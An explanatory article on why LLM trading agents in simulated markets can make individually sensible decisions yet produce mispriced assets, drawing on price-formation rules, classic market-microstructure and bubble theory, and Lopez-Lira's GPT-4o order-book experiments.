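# Why sensible trading by LLM agents can produce unexpected prices in simulated markets

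## How a simulated market turns the decisions of LLM agents into a price

A simulated market is a computer program in which artificial traders buy and sell an imaginary asset. Economists have long used such programs, alongside laboratory markets with human volunteers, to study how prices form. In recent years researchers have also filled them with LLM agents, which are traders whose decisions come from a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The model receives instructions and the current state of the market, and outputs its decision as text. Researchers then compare whether each agent's decisions make financial sense with what the market price does, and often find that sensible decisions produce unexpected prices. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, treats such simulations as a way to generate hypotheses about markets, and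 not yet as mature evidence about live trading.

A sensible trader can leave a wrong price uncorrected. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) prints the complete record of one decision by an agent running on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. The agent works out that a share is worth $28. The last trade was at $29, and the agent offers to sell 1,000 shares at $29.50 or better.

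The order is defensible, because the agent makes $1.50 a share by its own estimate if someone buys and loses nothing if nobody does. But other sellers were already offering 4,400 shares at $29 and 1,000 at $29.50. The market fills cheaper offers first, and older ones first when prices are equal, so buyers would have to take those 5,400 shares before they reached the agent's. The order therefore does nothing to bring the price down. The agent could have undercut the other sellers at $28.50, for a smaller profit. It could also have sold immediately to the buyers waiting at $28, but by its own estimate it would have made nothing.

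### What an agent receives and returns

At the start of each round, the program sends every agent a prompt. Part of the prompt stays the same in every round and sets the agent's role. For this agent, that part was one sentence telling the model that it is a speculator who "tries to profit from market inefficiencies". Lopez-Lira turns the same model into a value investor or a momentum trader by changing that text.

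The rest of the prompt changes from round to round. The speculator received the recent prices ($56, $28, $29 and $29), the terms of the dividend and the interest rate, and its own holdings of 10,000 shares and $988,500 in cash. It also received the order book, which lists unmatched limit orders (offers to buy or sell only at a stated price or better). The book included the agent's own earlier bid for 400 shares at $28. The line for the share's true value read "Unavailable", so the agent had to work it out.

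The agent's reply must follow a fixed form so that software can check it and pass it on to the market. It contains a valuation, a forecast of the next price, any orders, and a written reason for each step. The speculator valued the share at $28 and forecast a price of $29. These are consistent because a trader can think a share is overpriced and still expect it to stay that way for another round.

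Other studies vary this design. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) show their agents past prices, past volumes and their own trades, but not other agents' orders. The agents forecast the price for the current round and for two, five and ten rounds ahead, and earn a small cash reward for each forecast within 2.5 units of the actual price. An LLM retains nothing between calls unless the program supplies it, so each agent also keeps two text files, one for plans and one for insights, which it reads and rewrites every round. Ouyang and Sui (2026) use nearly the same design in *Dissecting AI Trading*.

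The agents' written reasons help researchers, who can only guess at what a human trader was thinking. Ouyang and Sui counted buying and selling words in the agents' files and found that the counts predicted the agents' later forecasts and orders. The files are therefore a fair guide to what an agent will do. But the reasons in them are still text generated by the model, and the finding does not prove that a stated reason produced the order.

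### Fundamental value

The speculator got its $28 from a standard formula. The fundamental value of a share, meaning its worth computed from expected dividends and the interest rate, is

fundamental value = expected dividend / interest rate = 1.40 / 0.05 = 28

The share pays a dividend of either $2.40 or $0.40 each round with equal probability, which averages $1.40. Cash earns 5% a round, so $28 in cash also earns $1.40, and a trader has no reason to prefer one to the other when the share costs $28. All future dividends, discounted at 5% a round, also add up to $28. If the market has a final round, the organisers can keep the share's value constant by buying back every share at $28 after that round.

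Mispricing is the gap between the market price and this value. A small gap costs a shareholder very little. At $29, the money tied up in one share could earn $1.45 a round as cash, so the holder gives up five cents by keeping the share. At $56, the price at which this market opened, the holder gives up $1.40.

The same formula gives 0.70 / 0.05 = 14 for the markets in Henning and colleagues and in Ouyang and Sui. It assumes that traders are indifferent to risk, whereas a cautious trader would pay less. It also leaves out resale, although someone who firmly expects to sell at $35 next round has a good reason to pay $30 now, whatever the dividends are worth.

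### Three ways to form a price

The program needs a rule to turn the agents' replies into a price. The studies use an order book, a call auction or a formula.

Lopez-Lira uses an order book in which buyers post bids and sellers post asks. A trade occurs when a bid is at least as high as an ask, which economists call a double auction. Unfilled limit orders stay in the book for later rounds, and the price changes as trades happen. This design comes closest to a real stock exchange, but LLMs answer too slowly for matching in real time. The program therefore collects a whole round of replies and shuffles them before processing them, so no agent can react to another's order within the round. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026) describes a market where some reaction is possible, because its 15 agents act one after another and later ones can meet a market that earlier orders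 have already changed.

Henning and colleagues, and Ouyang and Sui, use a call auction, in which all trades in a round happen at one price, the one at which the most shares change hands. Unfilled orders lapse, so there is no queue of old offers like the one that stood in front of the speculator. If no bid reaches any ask, nothing trades, but the program still reports the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest ask as that round's market price.

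A formula does away with the matching of buyers and sellers. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, ask six agents for nothing but a forecast of the next price, pay them for accuracy, and compute

price now = (average forecast of the next price + average dividend) / (1 + interest rate)

The dividend averages 3 and the interest rate is 5%, so the fundamental value is 60. If the forecasts average 60, the price is 60. If they average 100, the price is 98.10. Higher forecasts raise the price, a loop known as positive feedback. The agents hold no cash or shares, so they can't run out of money when they are optimistic or fail to find a buyer when they are pessimistic.

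Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, do let their agents trade, with a market maker who quotes prices to buyers and sellers alike. The price then moves with the imbalance of orders:

change in price = price impact × (shares bought − shares sold) / number of agents

A high price impact represents a thin market, in which modest orders move the price a lot. LiCalzi and Pellizzari (2003), in *Fundamentalists Clashing over the Book*, criticised older models built on similar rules because they have no explicit mechanism for two traders to meet, give the market maker unlimited funds to absorb any imbalance, and seldom hold traders to a budget. They instead simulated an order book with strict budgets. Every trader was a fundamentalist, meaning that they expected the price to reach fundamental value, but the traders disagreed about what that value was.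 Price changes still clustered near zero with occasional very large ones, as in real stock markets. No trader's strategy was designed to produce this pattern, and LiCalzi and Pellizzari attribute it to the trading rules.

The choice of rule would also decide what becomes of the speculator's reply:

| Rule | What counts from the reply | Effect on a price of $29 |
|---|---|---|
| Order book | The offer at $29.50, behind 5,400 other shares | None, until buyers take those shares |
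| Call auction | The offer, as supply at $29.50 and above | None, if the auction clears at $29 or below |
| Forecast formula | The $29 forecast alone | If every agent forecast $29: (29 + 1.40) / 1.05 = $28.95 |
| Net-order formula | 1,000 shares for sale, with no limit price | A fall, unless other agents buy as many |

The offer itself pushes the price down only under the net-order formula. None of the four calculations directly uses the $28 valuation, which is the only number that indicates the share is overpriced. Two studies can therefore report different prices even when their agents think alike, so a comparison between them has to start with the rule each one uses to set prices.

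### Three meanings of "rational"

Studies of these markets often describe agents as rational or irrational, and they do not all mean the same thing.

Sometimes "sensible" means little more than following instructions. Lopez-Lira's agents kept to their assigned strategies even when that lost them money, and Lopez-Lira adds in slides from November 2025 that LLMs do not care about money unless instructed to. By this standard, an agent told to follow trends is sensible when it buys a share because the price is rising, even if it values the share below that price.

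A more demanding sense of rationality is acting consistently on one's own beliefs. An agent that expects the price to rise should be more willing to buy than one that expects it to fall. This consistency and the fit between orders and goal together make up agent-level rationality, which is how well an agent's valuation, forecast and order fit each other and its goal, judged without looking at the market's result. The speculator does fairly well by this standard. Its offer fits its valuation but fits its forecast less well. At the forecast price of $29, nobody would pay the $29.50 it asked, so an agent whose role is to profit placed an order that it did not expect to fill in the next round.

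Economists usually mean something stricter, rational expectations, which assumes that forecasts are right on average, given how the market works and what others will do. A single reply cannot show whether an agent meets this standard, because the answer depends on everyone else. Henning and colleagues tested for it in several ways, including whether an agent's errors averaged zero and whether one round's error predicted the next. These two tests ranked the models differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, had an average error of only 0.09 in its shortest-range forecasts, but its errors were among the most predictable from one round to the next. The older GPT-3.5 guessed too high by 2.41 on average, but its errors were the least predictable.

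An agent can act consistently on poor beliefs. Ouyang and Sui's agents, which ran on fourteen different models, expected recent price rises to continue even though the fundamental value never changed, which violates rational expectations. Their trades followed these forecasts more closely than human investors' trades usually follow theirs. Ouyang and Sui suggest that this is because an LLM writes its forecast just before its order, and each piece of text it writes depends heavily on the text before it. If so, some of the consistency may come from the layout of the reply form.

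Rational expectations don't guarantee a price at fundamental value either. In the market of Saxena and colleagues, suppose the price is 70 and every agent forecasts 70.50 for the next round. The formula gives (70.50 + 3) / 1.05 = 70, so the price is consistent with the forecasts. The excess over the fundamental value of 60 can keep growing by 5% a round with every forecast correct, because the rise in price makes up for a dividend that is low relative to the price. Theorists call this a rational bubble. It could not last forever in this experiment because forecasts had a ceiling of 1,000, and once agents know of the ceiling, the only price consistent with rational expectations is 60.

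### What "unexpected" is measured against

A market's price path, volatility, trading volume and efficiency are system-level outcomes, which means they result from the agents' combined decisions and no single agent chooses them. An outcome can only be unexpected relative to a benchmark, and the studies use different benchmarks.

Fundamental value is the most common benchmark for a simulated price, but whether a price counts as a bubble also depends on the threshold a study sets. A bubble is a sustained price well above fundamental value, and Saxena and colleagues count one only when the price stays above five times that value for at least three rounds. By their standard, a share with a fundamental value of $28 that traded at $56 for the whole experiment would not be in a bubble.

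LLM markets can also be compared with human markets, and a model that prices poorly against theory may do well in that comparison. Henning and colleagues ran nineteen markets with people under the same conditions as their LLM markets. Of their six models, GPT-3.5 produced the prices furthest from fundamental value, with an average squared gap of 26, whereas the figure for the average human price was 430. GPT-3.5's prices were higher than theory predicts but unusually stable for a market of this type. However, *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that LLM agents in a double auction converged less well than people do on the competitive equilibrium, where supply meets demand.

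The closest benchmark for the puzzle of the $29.50 offer is the outcome we would predict from tests of single agents. Each test shows one agent a fixed market situation and records its decision, which does not affect any price. Lopez-Lira ran these tests at prices from 0.1 to 3.5 times fundamental value, and the value investors tended to buy below that value and sell above it. In the full markets, a price that began at $14 rose to fundamental value, but one that began at $56 stayed far too high, whereas the single-agent results would predict that both mispricings disappear. The comparison is loose because the full markets included optimists, market makers, speculators and ordinary investors, but no designated value investors.

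Ross and colleagues argue that good agents can produce poor collective behaviour in ways that no individual evaluation can detect. Their own evidence slightly qualifies this claim. When they gave seven models the same 64 market situations, one model at a time, the parts of the trades that mispricing did not explain tended to agree across models. Separate tests can therefore reveal this warning sign if someone compares the results. But no such test produces a price. A price requires orders from many agents and a rule for combining them, and it then goes into every agent's next prompt.

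## What economic theory says about adding up individual decisions

Economists studied how individual decisions add up to a price long before LLMs existed. They found that a market can allocate goods almost perfectly even when its traders choose at random, and that traders who reason well can still keep a price away from fundamental value.

### Random bids in a double auction

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the people in a laboratory double auction with programs that bid at random. In this kind of market, the experimenter gives each buyer a private value for the good and each seller a private cost. If a buyer with a value of 100 pays 70 to a seller with a cost of 40, each earns 30. Allocative efficiency is the traders' total earnings as a share of the maximum they could have earned together.

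Gode and Sunder's trading programs did not learn or try to make a profit. Their only restriction was a budget constraint, which stopped each buyer from bidding above its value and each seller from asking for less than its cost. This was enough to bring efficiency close to 100%. Gode and Sunder concluded that a double auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence.

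The result makes more sense given how little efficiency depends on the price. A trade between the buyer at 100 and the seller at 40 creates a gain of 60 whether the price is 45 or 95, because the price only divides the gain between them. Efficiency falls when a worthwhile trade never happens or the wrong people trade, and random bidding under the constraint makes both fairly unlikely. Suppose a rival buyer has a value of 50. If each buyer picks a bid at random between zero and its value, the buyer with the value of 100 bids higher three times out of four, so the more valuable trade usually happens even though nobody is aiming for it.

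In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat dispute both Gode and Sunder's use of the term "budget constraint" and their conclusion that the auction rules alone produce efficiency. A real budget constraint stops a buyer from bidding more money than they have. It doesn't stop someone with 500 in cash from paying 120 for a good they value at 100. To prevent that, the market's organisers would have to know every buyer's private value and confiscate any cash above it. Refusing to buy at a loss is individual rationality, which in this literature means taking part only in trades that leave one no worse off. When Gode and Sunder removed the restriction, efficiency fell, and Gjerstad and Shachat infer that the efficiency comes from the traders' behaviour and not just from the auction rules. They add that Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter had already proved in 1975 that random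 proposals reach an efficient allocation in a broad class of economies if nobody proposes a trade that would make them worse off.

Gjerstad and Shachat also dispute the claim that prices in these markets converge on the equilibrium price. In the simulations with constrained random traders, the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53, compared with 1.70 in markets with people. With programs that used past bids and asks to estimate which offers would succeed, it was 1.74. They ask whether anyone would say a wheat market had settled if one contract sold for $624, the next for $371 and a later one for $736.

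The reply is convincing about the constraint, but much of the original finding still holds. Refusing to trade at a loss is a very low standard of rationality, yet it was enough for these traders to allocate the goods well. Reaching an accurate price took some learning. The same traders can therefore produce an efficient allocation at an inaccurate price, so high efficiency in a study doesn't show that the price was right.

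### Paying more than a share is worth

The buyers in these auctions had a fixed number above which any purchase was a loss. A buyer of shares has no such number, because they can sell the share to someone else later. Harrison and Kreps (1978), in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, call it speculative behaviour when the right to resell makes investors willing to pay more than they would if they had to hold the share forever. For a trader who is indifferent to risk, the limit is

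most a trader will pay now = (expected next price + expected dividend) / (1 + interest rate)

Saxena and colleagues use this formula to set the price in their forecasting market, but here it describes what one trader is willing to pay. Although it covers only one round, Harrison and Kreps prove that if nobody can expect a profit from buying, holding for one round and selling, then nobody can expect a profit from a longer plan either.

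In the markets of Henning and colleagues, the share pays an average dividend of 0.70, the interest rate is 5% and the fundamental value is 14. A trader who expects the next price to be 14 will pay up to (14 + 0.70) / 1.05 = 14. One who expects 16 will pay up to 16.70 / 1.05, or about 15.90, and one who expects 17 will pay up to about 16.86. All three can agree that the dividends are worth 14 and differ only in what they expect someone else to pay in the next round.

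The expected price is an average, so a trader can pay 15.90 without being sure that the share will stay expensive. Someone who thinks the next price is equally likely to be 18 or 14 also expects 16 on average. If the price drops to 14, they end the round with 14.70 in share and dividend, which is 2.00 less than if they had kept the cash and let it grow to 16.70. They accepted this risk for an equal chance of gaining 2.00.

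This reasoning fails near the end of a market in which the organisers buy back every share at 14. Shares bought in the final round cannot be resold to another trader, so nobody should pay more than (14 + 0.70) / 1.05 = 14 for them. In the round before, a trader can justify paying 15.90 only by expecting somebody to make the mistake of paying about 16 in the final round. A trader who trusts everyone else to avoid that mistake will pay no more than 14. The same argument applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

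Economists call this backward induction. It requires each trader to know the share's value and to believe that the others know it, will act on it, and believe the same of everyone else. With twenty rounds left, a trader can easily doubt one of these conditions, and it is then sensible to pay extra in the hope of reselling. In the final round, the beliefs of others no longer matter, and hopes of resale cannot explain a price above 14.

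### Buying ahead of trend followers

The classical defence of speculators is that they cannot push prices away from value for long. A speculator who drives prices further from value must buy high and sell low, and people who do that eventually run out of money. Milton Friedman argued that calling speculation destabilising is largely the same as saying that speculators lose money (quoted in De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1987).

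The same economists later built a model in which this defence fails. *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989; published 1990) adds traders who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Rational speculators who see good news coming can then profit by buying before these trend followers do. Their early purchases start the price rise that the trend followers react to.

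*Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing* (Arnold and Brunner, 2012) restates the model date by date, so it can be followed with numbers. Suppose an asset is worth $50 and cash earns no interest. News then adds $2 to the asset's expected payoff, which arrives on day 3 and remains uncertain until then. Speculators learn the news on day 1 and ordinary investors on day 2. Trend followers ignore the news and, on day 2, buy one share for every dollar the price rose on day 1.

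Without speculators, nobody trading on day 1 knows the news, so the price stays at 50 and the trend followers have no rise to follow. On day 2 the ordinary investors learn the news and the price moves to 52, the correct value.

With speculators, the price rises on day 1, so the trend followers will buy on day 2, and someone has to sell to them. Suppose the speculators and ordinary investors together will sell short three shares for every dollar the price is above 52. (Selling short means selling a borrowed share in the hope of buying it back for less.) They won't sell more because the payoff could still turn out high. The day-2 market then balances at 53. The trend followers want three shares, one for each dollar the price has risen from 50, and the others sell them three because the price is one dollar above 52. The speculators can work this out on day 1 and would buy at any price below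 53, so the price goes straight to 53 that day.

In general,

price change = value of the news × a / (a − b)

where *a* is the number of shares that informed investors sell for each dollar of overpricing and *b* is the number that trend followers buy for each dollar of price rise. Here it gives 2 × 3 / (3 − 1) = 3. As *b* gets closer to *a*, the overreaction grows without limit.

On day 2 the speculators have sold the asset short at 53. It pays 52 on average, so they expect to profit at the trend followers' expense. Whether 53 is the wrong price depends partly on what "wrong" means. The speculators take a real risk by selling short, and Arnold and Brunner point out that the extra dollar can be seen as a fair reward for bearing the risk that the trend followers create.

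The more serious objection concerns timing. Arnold and Brunner add one more trading day before the payoff and let the trend followers respond only to the most recent price change. In this version, the speculators prevent a pricing error. With them, the price goes to 52 on day 1 and stays there. The trend followers still buy on day 2, but the speculators sell to them at no premium because they can buy the shares back on day 3 at the same price. Without speculators, the price reaches 52 only on day 2, the trend followers buy in response on day 3, and the price overshoots to about 52.67.

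Rational speculation can therefore destabilise a price, but it does not always do so. When news arrives only once, the effect depends on how strongly trend followers are still reacting to the original jump on the last day of trading. To apply the model to a simulated market, a researcher would need to know how many trend-following agents there are and how far back they look.

### Riding a bubble that nobody can burst alone

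In De Long and colleagues' model, speculators cannot fully correct the price because selling short is risky. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) describes a bubble that survives even though the informed traders do not mind risk and together have enough money to end it.

In their model, a share price grows faster than money held in cash. At first, good news justifies the growth. At a random moment the fundamental value falls behind, but enthusiastic outsiders keep the price rising at the old rate. The informed traders discover this one after another, and none knows whether they found out early or late. The outsiders can absorb sales from only some of the informed traders, so once enough of them have sold, the price drops to the fundamental value.

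One informed trader who sells early does not move the price and misses further gains. Waiting is also risky, because the crash may come first. The trader should sell when

chance of a crash × bubble's share of the price > growth of the price beyond what cash earns

where the chance and the growth are both measured over a short period, such as one round.

Suppose the price grows by 2 percentage points a round more than cash, it takes 25 rounds for a critical number of traders to find out about the bubble, and the bubble was about equally likely to have begun in any round. If everyone waits equally long after finding out, a trader who is due to sell could be the first of that critical group, the last, or anywhere in between. The trader therefore faces about a 1 in 25, or 4%, chance of a crash in the next round. Selling becomes worthwhile when the expected loss from a crash, which is 4% of the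 bubble's share of the price, equals the 2% extra gain from holding. This happens when the bubble makes up half of the price.

If fundamental value grows only as fast as cash, the bubble takes about 35 rounds to reach that size. Enough traders know about it by round 25 to burst it, but each waits about 10 rounds after finding out before selling. Traders are tempted to wait until the bubble makes up more of the price if it grows faster or if the news spreads more slowly.

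Everyone knows that the bubble must end eventually, but backward induction does not correct the price here because it needs a common starting point, such as a known redemption date, and these traders have none. By round 25 a critical number of traders know about the bubble, but they don't know that a critical number know. They would not learn that until round 50, and in this example the bubble has burst by then.

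An event with no bearing on a share's value, such as an announcement, can cause a crash if enough traders treat it as the moment to sell. If too few sell, the bubble survives. Traders then infer that it began later than the sellers had feared, and the sellers buy back in.

Abreu and Brunnermeier compare their traders to hedge fund managers during the internet boom of the late 1990s. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran an $8.2 billion fund, kept it in technology stocks even though he knew they were overvalued. He explained afterwards, "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth."

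The explanation is hard to apply to LLM markets. It assumes that sales do not move the price until they reach the critical number, because otherwise traders could tell from the price how many others had already sold. But in an order book or under a net-order formula, even modest sales can move the price. The explanation also requires informed traders to learn of the overpricing at different times, and Abreu and Brunnermeier show that the bubble disappears as these differences shrink to zero. Agents that receive the same facts about dividends in the same round have much less reason to sell at different times. If a bubble forms among them, a researcher should first look for another cause, such as agents that expect rising prices to keep rising.

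### When pessimists cannot sell short

Some markets forbid short selling, and others make it costly. Edward Miller argued in 1977 that prices in these markets tend towards the optimists' valuations. For example, three groups of traders might value a share at 12, 14 and 16, and each group might have enough money to buy all 100 shares available. Members of the most optimistic group outbid everyone else and compete with each other until the price is 16, although the average valuation is 14. The pessimists can sell their shares, but after that they can't act on their view. If they could sell short, they would add to the supply at 16 and push the price down.

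In Miller's model, the price never exceeds the most optimistic investor's valuation. Harrison and Kreps show that a price can exceed that valuation when traders consider resale. In their example, a share pays a dividend of either 0 or 1 each period, and a payment one period away is worth three quarters of the same payment today. Two groups of investors see the same history but disagree about the chance of a dividend next period. After a period without a dividend, group A puts that chance at 1/2 and group B at 1/3. After a period with a dividend, A puts it at 1/3 and B at 3/4. Neither group ever revises these beliefs.

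| Most recent dividend | Value to A if held forever | Value to B if held forever | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.45 | 1.85 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.91 | 2.08 |

(The article prints the last price as 2.04, but the fraction it gives, 27/13, is 2.08.)

Group B values the share more highly in both situations, at 1.45 or 1.91, but A also buys it at times because it can resell to B. If A buys after a period without a dividend, it can wait for the next dividend and sell to B for 1.91, which makes the share worth 1.75 to A. B can then sell to A at that price when the dividends stop, so the most B will pay after a dividend rises to 2.03. This raises A's limit again, and the process settles at the prices in the last column. Each group buys when it is more hopeful than the other about the next dividend and sells when it is less hopeful. Both pay more than they think the dividends are worth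 because they correctly predict the prices at which they can resell.

The extra that investors pay for the right to resell disappears when only one period remains, or when all investors hold the same beliefs and the price contains no rational bubble. Harrison and Kreps's basic idea does not require a strict ban on short selling, and they expected some speculation to survive without one, though in a less visible form. They do assume that everyone foresees the price in every possible future situation, which they call a "heroic assumption".

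Evidence from real stock markets is divided. *Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns* reports higher returns on shares that analysts disagree about more, whereas Miller's argument implies that such shares start out overpriced and then do worse. *Short-Sale Constraints, Differences of Opinion, and Overvaluation* finds systematic overpricing only where both investors disagree and short selling is difficult. It argues that earlier tests looked at only one of these conditions, which may explain part of the conflict.

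For simulated markets, this means checking which trades the pessimists could make. The GPT-4o speculator in Lopez-Lira's market owned far more shares than it offered for sale, so a short-sale ban does not explain why it failed to bring the price down.

### Why a market need not behave like one large trader

The unusual prices described so far came from resale, trend followers or disagreement. Theorems from the 1970s show that even without these, a market of sensible individuals can have few of the good properties of their individual decisions.

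The theorems concern excess demand, which is the amount of a good that people want at given prices minus the amount that exists. A market is in equilibrium when excess demand is zero. For a single textbook consumer, this happens at one set of relative prices, and prices that adjust to shortages and surpluses will reach it. In *Market Excess Demand Functions*, Sonnenschein (1972) proved that when we add up many such consumers, excess demand for a good can follow any polynomial within a range of relative prices, so its curve can rise and fall as many times as we like.

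Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu extended the result, now known as the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent*, gives a precise version. Only three properties of individual excess demand are sure to survive the addition:

- it changes smoothly, without jumps, as prices change;
- only relative prices matter, so doubling every price changes nothing;
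- the total value of what people want equals the total value of what they own (Walras' law).

Debreu proved that for any function with these three properties, we can invent a group of textbook consumers whose total excess demand is exactly that function, as long as no price gets too close to zero.

The good properties of individual decisions get lost in the total because a price change also makes some people richer and others poorer. When the price of wheat rises, farmers who own wheat gain and people who must buy it lose. If the farmers spend much of their gain on wheat, total demand for wheat can rise with its price over some range. The market may then have several equilibrium prices, some of them unstable. If the price drifts slightly above an unstable equilibrium, demand exceeds supply and pushes the price up further.

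Debreu chooses the consumers to fit a given curve, so his theorem shows that strange markets are possible but not how common they are. The traders in the theorem also make no forecasts and resell nothing, so it cannot explain a bubble. Under special assumptions, a market does act like a single consumer, for example if everyone has identical tastes and richer people buy more of the same mix of goods. Such cases are rare. *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, by Jackson and Yariv, finds that a single agent can represent a population only under strong restrictions on its members' preferences.

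Kirman criticised modelling a whole economy as one "representative" person, partly because this person may react differently from the people represented. For instance, rules that limit borrowing to buy shares affect only some investors, so a representative who matched the market before the rules may not match it afterwards. Kirman also describes an example by Michael Jerison in which the representative makes the same choices as two people combined, but prefers situation X to situation Y when both of them prefer Y. An economy with only one person also has no trade.

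Kirman concludes that there is "simply no direct relation between individual and collective behavior". This claims more than the theorem shows, since three properties do carry over from individuals to the total. He also suggests that differences between people may make their combined behavior more regular than it would be if they were similar.

His objections also apply to tests of one agent at a time, such as those Lopez-Lira ran on LLM agents. Multiplying one agent's order by twenty treats that agent as a representative trader. In an actual market of twenty copies, some would hold mostly cash and others mostly shares, so a price rise would enrich some more than others and could change how much each can buy.

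## An order-book market in which an overpriced share stayed overpriced

In a study from April 2025, Lopez-Lira ran every LLM agent on GPT-4o and tested the model both alone and in a market, so we can see how well one agent's decisions predict a price.

In the main market, eight agents trade the $28 share for 15 rounds through an order book. Most start with $1,000,000 in cash and 10,000 shares, but the two market makers start with 20 times as much of both. Agents can't borrow money or sell shares they don't own. Dividends and interest go into a separate account that agents can't use for trading, so these payments don't add to the cash available to buy shares. Even so, the agents start with $100 in cash for every share, which is enough for them to pay $56 a share.

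### One agent at a time

The single-agent tests covered prices from $2.80 to $98 for a share worth $28. The program built an order book around each price and repeated the trial several times, resetting the agent each time.

The value investors tended to follow their prompt, which tells them to buy undervalued assets and sell overvalued ones. Momentum traders paid less attention to value and more to recent price changes. Agents typically placed larger orders when the price was far from their own valuation. A market of these value investors should therefore correct a price of $14 or $56.

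### Two opening prices

In the market that opened at $14, the price clearly converged towards $28, but in the one that opened at $56, it was still far above $28 after 15 rounds. Many agents in the $56 market kept valuing the share well above $28, although the dividend and the interest rate were the same in both markets. Lopez-Lira concludes that under these conditions LLM agents correct underpricing better than overpricing.

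The evidence for this is thin. Lopez-Lira describes one price path for each opening price and does not report how much the price varies between repeated runs. In the study's worked example, the market with the speculator who offered shares at $29.50 also opened at $56, but the price fell to $28 in the first round on a trade of only 100 shares. Chance may therefore explain part of the difference between the two main runs.

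GPT-4o is also an old model. Ross and colleagues used newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that these models traded against mispricing and brought prices closer to value than random traders did.

Lopez-Lira did not test why the price stayed high. Some clues come from other runs, reported in Lopez-Lira's March 2025 draft, which describes a different market, and in slides from November 2025.

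| Run | Agents | Opening price | Rounds | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April paper, low start | 2 default investors, 2 optimists, 2 market makers, 2 speculators | $14 | 15 | Rose towards $28 |
| April paper, high start | The same | $56 | 15 | Stayed well above $28 |
| April paper, worked example | A speculator and unnamed others | $56 | At least 4 | $28 after one round, then $29 |
| March draft | 20 optimists, value investors and contrarians | About $100 | 20, then a buy-back at $28 | Peaked near $118, ended near $28 |
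| Slides, short selling | 3 short sellers, 2 optimists | $45 | 10 | A chart with no stated result |
| Slides, messages | 2 influencers, 4 herd followers, 2 value investors, 1 contrarian | $28 | 5 | Rose to $30.80, then fell |

### The traders were different

The two main markets included no value investors, so any correction had to come from other traders.

Lopez-Lira prompted the optimists to believe that the larger dividend of $2.40 had an 80–90% chance in each round, though its actual chance was 50%. If they were right, the average dividend would be $2.00 to $2.20, and the share would be worth $40 to $44. Traders with this belief help to correct a price of $14, but they also keep buying after it passes $28. This would produce the kind of asymmetry that Lopez-Lira found.

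However, this belief cannot justify a price of $56, because even someone certain of receiving $2.40 every round would value the share at only $48. Optimists who acted only on their dividend forecasts should have sold at $56. If they kept buying, they either hoped to resell at a higher price or had misvalued the share.

The market makers had no reason to correct the price either. They were prompted to bid 1–3% below the current price and offer shares 1–3% above it. At a price of $56, they would bid between $54.32 and $55.44 and ask between $56.56 and $57.68, whatever the dividends were worth. Because these quotes slow price changes in both directions, they help explain why the $56 price lasted, but they don't explain why the $14 price failed to last.

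Markets with other kinds of agents suggest that whether a share stays overpriced depends partly on who is trading. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that prices typically stayed near fundamental value in markets without these assigned roles. In *ABIDES-MARL* (2025), agents that had learned to trade by trial and error brought prices towards fundamental value from both above and below. That market also used an order book, so an order book does not by itself keep a share overpriced.

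### Valuations that followed the price

Many agents in the $56 market valued the share far above $28, and valuations in the $14 market rose over time towards $28. Anchoring is a more likely cause of this rise than the optimists' instructions, which cannot explain it because they did not change. An agent anchors when it moves its estimate towards a number that happens to be in view, which in these markets was the current price.

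High valuations can also cause a high price, so a correlation between them does not prove anchoring. The opening rounds are more informative because Lopez-Lira chose the opening prices, so the agents' valuations could not have influenced them. If agents given the same dividend information valued the share higher in the $56 market from the start, the price must have affected their valuations.

Other experiments make this plausible. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) told LLM sellers to use anchoring in price negotiations and found that it influenced LLMs much as it influences people. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were less susceptible. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) also found a milder effect in reasoning models, though no remedy it tested removed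 the bias completely. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, so agents that use one might value the share better.

The speculator's correct calculation of $28 does not rule out anchoring, because the price was $29 by then and an estimate pulled towards that price would have been almost right.

If anchoring is the main cause, the result is less surprising, because agents that believe a share is worth $50 have no reason to sell it at $45. The error would then lie in the agents' individual valuations, and a researcher could detect it without running a market, by showing agents the same dividend at different prices and asking what the share is worth.

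### Offers that waited for a buyer

A price can also stay too high when traders value the share correctly. The speculator's offer to sell at $29.50 was sensible, but it didn't push the price down because 5,400 other shares were ahead of it. If every owner holds out for a little more than the share is worth, the price can stay at $29 even if they all agree that the share is overpriced.

Patient selling is a much weaker explanation at a price of $56. Suppose an agent values the share at $28, the best bid is $55, and the agent could instead ask for $57. Selling now earns $27 for certain. Waiting earns $29 if a buyer comes, and nothing if the price collapses first. The agent should wait only if the chance of a sale at $57 is above 27/29, or about 93%. Patient selling can therefore explain a gap of a dollar or two between price and value, but with a gap of $28, well-informed owners should sell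 quickly.

Agents may still be more patient as sellers than as buyers. In the March draft, Lopez-Lira reports that optimists used market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price, for 91.4% of their trades, while value investors used them for 26.4%. Eager buyers and patient sellers tend to keep a price high. However, the contrarians, who also sold when prices looked excessive, used market orders 82.5% of the time.

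### No short selling

Miller argued that a short-sale ban can prevent pessimists from acting on their view. This probably did not happen in the April market, because other agents owned enough shares to meet all of the optimists' demand without selling short. At $56, the two optimists' combined $2,000,000 would have bought about 35,700 shares. The default investors and speculators alone owned 40,000, and the market makers owned many more.

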